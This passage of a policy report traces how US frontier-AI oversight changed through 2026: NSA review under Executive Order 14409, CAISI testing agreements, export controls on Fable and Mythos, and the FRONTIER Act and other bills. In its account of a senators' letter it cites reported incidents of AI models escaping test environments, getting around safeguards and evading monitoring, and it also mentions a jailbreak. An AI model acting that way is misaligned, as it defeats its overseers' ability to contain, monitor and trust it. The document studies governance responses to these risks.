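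The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes leaving the NSA in place but having outside assessors check its work. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which ones meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is there to catch an error. It suggests federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as the assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from developers because their contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

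That would help catch technical mistakes, if it could fit within a 30-day review. It would do less to counter institutional pressure, because the assessors would work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The same proposal would have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. This looks easier to adopt, since a list of qualifications for a bank or power company need not reveal anything about a model.

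Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton and Kratsios to ask for more testing capacity in several places at once. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Rounds is the Republican chair of the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. The Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* announced the letter on 13 October, a day after the report about moving CAISSI's officials.

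The senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped test environments, got around safeguards, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. They wanted NIST and CAISSI to write standards faster, and called for auditing and for AI tools that defend against attacks. They asked the administration to ensure that CAISSI had the budget and technical expertise to keep up with frontier models. They also wanted CAISSI, the Energy Department, the national laboratories and other suitable federal facilities to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks, with qualified outside testers adding to that work.

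This would avoid a choice between science and secrecy, since a civilian centre and a weapons laboratory could each test for the dangers they understand best. It would not settle who decides when their findings conflict, and it would cost far more than $10 million a year. The senators asked the administration for the money, but Congress sets the budget. Cantwell may soon have more influence over the centre, because she is in line to chair the committee that oversees NIST when Democrats take over the Senate in January.

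## How the frameworks have been revised in practice

Officials have repeatedly revised the arrangements for frontier models since 2023, usually without asking for public comment first. The Super Intelligence Force could soon change them again, as it has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI.

### The methods of revision

| Method | Example | Who took part | What the public could see |
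|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation by a new president | Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day he returned to office. | Trump and his advisers | The text, which gave no reason specific to AI |
| Review with deadlines | Executive Order 14179 gave three officials 180 days to write an AI action plan. | White House officials and agencies | The order and the finished plan |
| Replacement of OMB guidance | OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025. | OMB | Both memoranda in full |
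| Renegotiated agreements | CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. | CAISI and the two companies | An outline of the terms |
| Renamed agency | Lutnick turned AISI into CAISI in June 2025. | The Commerce Secretary | A statement listing the centre's tasks |
| Draft altered under lobbying | Trump cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30 before signing Executive Order 14409. | Officials, and the executives and advisers who could reach Trump | A leaked draft, press reports and the signed order |
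| Secret change of threshold | The NSA could move the classified threshold for covered models, though no change is publicly known. | The NSA and the agencies it works with | Nothing |

OMB's revision was the easiest to follow because anyone could compare the old memoranda with the new ones, and doing so showed that officials had exaggerated their break with Biden's policy. Pompilio could compare the two versions of Trump's testing order only because Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May. Without the leak, the public would have known that Trump cancelled a signing, but not that the review period then shrank by two thirds.

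The secret threshold is even harder to track because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, Executive Order 14409 does not publicly define a covered frontier model. The NSA could start or stop reviewing a whole class of models, and only the affected developers might notice.

Formal rulemaking gives outsiders a much clearer right to take part, but it has produced little. Anyone could comment on BIS's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports, but BIS never finalized the proposal. BIS ended the diffusion rule in November 2026 with an interim final rule, so it did not have to wait for comments.

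### Which models are covered, and when the government sees them

Most of the frameworks include some test of which models they cover and some arrangement for the government to examine those models before release.

| Date | Test for covered models | Government access before release |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | More powerful than any model then released | None promised |
| October 2023 | Dangerous abilities, with an interim threshold of 10^26 training operations | None, but developers had to report test results |
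| August 2024 | The major new models of two companies | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it |
| January 2025 | No general test after the revocation; 10^26 for exports of unpublished weights | The two agreements continued |
| May 2026 | No public threshold in CAISI's agreements | Five developers had agreed to it |
| June 2026 | A classified threshold for cyber abilities | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
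| July 2026 | Reportedly, state-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks | Reportedly, a version close to public release |

The test for which models are covered was first a public comparison, then a public numerical threshold, and is now a secret judgment. The current test reflects a model's actual abilities better than the threshold did, but only the government can apply it.

The federal government never changed the threshold of 10^26 operations, although Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly. BIS kept the threshold in its 2024 proposal and used it again in the diffusion rule. California then put it into SB 53, and it is in the main frontier bill now before Congress. The threshold has probably lasted because it is simple to write into law and there is no agreement on a better public test.

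Government access to AI models before release has mostly expanded. No company promised it in 2023, two had agreed to it by the end of 2024, and five had by May 2026. Trump ended the reporting requirement on his first day back in office, but the non-binding access agreements continued under him and grew in number. One likely reason is that they imposed no duty on unwilling companies and could continue without a decision from the president, so nobody had to defend them. Large developers also saw cooperation as a way to avoid harsher measures.

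The length of the government's access to a model became a subject of negotiation only in 2026. Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had already called in Lawfare for a fixed "kick the tires" period, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Trump eventually approved a maximum of 30 days, which limits the government's time with a model but doesn't guarantee it any.

### How long the instruments lasted

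Executive Order 14110 was in effect for 448 days before it was revoked. The table shows how long the other main instruments lasted, where exact dates are available.

| Instrument | In force from | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | 448 days |
| AISI, under its original name | 1 November 2023 | 3 June 2025 | 580 days |
| OMB memorandum M-24-10 | March 2024 | 3 April 2025 | About a year |
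| Testing agreements, on their original terms | August 2024 | May 2026 at the latest | Up to 21 months |
| NSM-25 | 24 October 2024 | 5 June 2026 | 589 days |
| Diffusion rule | 13 January 2025 | 19 November 2026 | 675 days |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Still in force | 182 days by 1 December 2026 |

These figures overstate how long some of the instruments had any effect. The diffusion rule lasted longest, but for 555 of its 675 days BIS had told its staff to ignore it. BIS gave that instruction two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule. OMB replaced its purchasing memorandum, M-24-18, 11 days after most of its terms began to apply to new solicitations. Biden's officials finished several of their strongest measures so late that Trump's officials decided whether to put them into practice.

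The White House reported that agencies met every deadline in the first year of Executive Order 14110, but its count included draft guidance from NIST.

Five of the more important deadlines in Trump's orders can be checked, and agencies met one of them. The action plan was a day late, OMB's two April 2025 memoranda were ten days late, and its guidance on ideological bias was three weeks late. These delays did little harm. The Commerce Department's review of state AI laws, due on 11 March 2026, was still unpublished in the spring, which was more serious because other agencies could not act until they had it.

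Agencies met the deadline for the testing framework, finishing it on 31 July 2026, a day early. The White House then refused to publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether it does what the order required. They have the same difficulty with some deadlines in NSPM-11, which called for a classified annex.

### What sets off a revision

The change of president explains most of what happened in the first half of 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office and told agencies to review the policies that remained. The change of president explains less well how much each policy changed, since OMB kept most of its safeguards and NSM-25 stayed in place for more than 16 months of Trump's term. It also doesn't explain why Trump invited developers to submit their models in 2026.

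New capabilities explain that reversal better. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* how Anthropic's Mythos had reshaped the administration's attitude to AI risk. The timing supports this account, since CAISI announced its new agreements 28 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Trump signed the testing order 28 days after that. But some of the planning had begun before Mythos, and models had improved throughout 2025 without prompting any new federal review.

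Incidents have had less consistent effects. Commerce imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos three days after their release, once officials had learned of a jailbreak. By contrast, the agencies' testing framework reportedly included no process for telling the public about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, even though OpenAI had confirmed the break-in before the agencies finished the framework. Plans for an early-warning system came only in the autumn.

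Members of Congress responded to the break-in faster, but only with proposals. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a House bill unveiled by 23 July would let the government restrict or shut down risky models. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to another bill, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. An executive agency can act within days when it already has a suitable power, as Commerce did, but it needs much longer to build a new system.

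Industry pressure clearly delayed the testing order and shortened the review, but it did not stop the order and has not always favoured looser rules. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) attributed the controls on Fable partly to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, though the head of BIS denied that the decision was based on a call. If Schneider is right, Jassy's call helped take a competitor's model off the market in June, after a call from Sacks had held up a voluntary review in May.

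Scheduled review has achieved the least. The Commerce Department never finished the regular updates that Biden's order called for. The reviews Trump ordered in 2025 produced new documents on a timetable, but he ordered them because the presidency had changed hands. OMB's guidance on ideological bias expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise, which will be a better test of whether officials revise a policy because a deadline has arrived.

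Any general explanation is tentative because it rests on only two presidents and a few years. Elections seem to have set the overall direction, while Mythos and the Fable jailbreak determined when Trump's officials acted. Companies had most influence over the terms.

The 2026 midterms may affect the next round of voluntary agreements even though the president did not change. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight. It advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Companies that follow this advice may promise less, or word their promises more vaguely.

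### Flexibility against stability

Executive action can keep up with rapid changes in AI. The government had a voluntary testing order eight weeks after Mythos appeared, and it could change its classified benchmarks as models improved. The executive branch can also correct mistakes quickly. Lutnick lifted the last of the controls on Fable and Mythos 18 days after imposing them, whereas a statute with a bad threshold might stay in force for years.

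LawAI makes a related argument for "radical optionality", which means preserving democratic governments' ability to make good decisions about transformative AI. It urges governments in general to adopt policies that improve safety without hindering innovation much, and its essay is not about executive orders. The argument is a good reason to act early and keep options open, but not obviously a reason to prefer rules that a president can quickly revoke.

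Frazier and Rozenshtein made the opposing case on 26 May, after Trump had cancelled the signing and before he approved the revised order. They thought the draft was about as modest as a frontier AI policy could be. Yet Sacks had stopped it with a call that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", according to an official they quote. Their main complaint was that the White House had no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI, so policy depended on whoever had spoken to the president last.

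They expected this to slow the use of AI and to invite an overreaction after a serious attack. A large company or power supplier might delay using a new model if it couldn't tell what the risks were. They concluded that, under this administration, stability would have to come from Congress.

They wrote that the administration's policy went no further than voluntary measures, but 17 days later Commerce imposed a binding licence requirement on Anthropic. The same episode supports their complaint that there was no reliable process, although it also shows that signing the order was not enough to create one. An author note for a podcast by Rozenshtein and colleagues lists Rozenshtein as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, on leave from the University of Minnesota. The biography on the May article did not mention Anthropic.

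Others reached similar conclusions that summer. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) called the government's conduct "vibe policymaking" and complained of "ad hoc, deal-by-deal reactions" without a clear standard or a predictable process. Bailey also wrote that the country had no institution built to measure frontier risk or act on it. CAISI does exist to measure such risks, but Bailey is right that no institution was built to act on them. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. They argued that the current approach created uncertainty for industry and national security.

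Much of this criticism is about secrecy and personal access, and the government could reduce both while still being able to move quickly. The Federation of American Scientists proposes changing Executive Order 14409 to include published criteria for trusted partners and outside checks on the NSA's assessments. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

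With these changes, someone outside the NSA could question a badly chosen threshold, and companies could see when the criteria for partners changed. The NSA could also announce that it had changed the threshold without revealing the new figure. All of this could probably be done without a new law, so a later president could also undo it.

### What Congress would fix in statute

The narrowest of the main bills would write CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount.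 Under the bill, a Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish the centre without Congress, but Congress would still have to approve its funding separately.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. LawAI considered the bill the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it as written. LawAI wanted narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

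In July the two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below. Revenue and spending on AI development are measured over 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
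| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to records and assessments |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by rule, after public notice and comment. The summary includes no power to lower them. The government could therefore exempt harmless models from the requirements as computing got cheaper, but could not use this rulemaking power to cover a small, efficient model that turned out to be dangerous.

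The verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that, since they would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

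The bill's emergency powers address many of the objections to the Fable letter. Commerce could restrict or suspend a model, including its development and internal use, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless Commerce made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing, where Commerce would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

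Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the new procedure. But Lutnick justified the Fable letter by citing the danger that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, and a future secretary could try to use the same justification to avoid the procedure.

Commerce would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering safety frameworks, verifiers, and changes to models and frameworks. This looks optimistic, since BIS did not finish even one reporting rule in the 448 days that Biden's order was in force. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill relies heavily on the new Under Secretary but creates the post in one line of its definitions.

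The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. It targets laws in California, New York and Illinois, but would leave states free to regulate how people use AI. The White House wants to go further and keep states out of regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the limits on states and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

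A 2025 Senate bill is stricter about testing. It would require the Energy Department to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A developer that didn't comply could not release its model, even as open source, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Access before release would thus become a condition of release. The FRONTIER Act instead relies mainly on outside verifiers and auditors.

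None of these bills had become law by December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act at once (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

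Bills still pending when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who will then control both chambers, are preparing legislation to require independent testing of advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. He could veto a testing bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.
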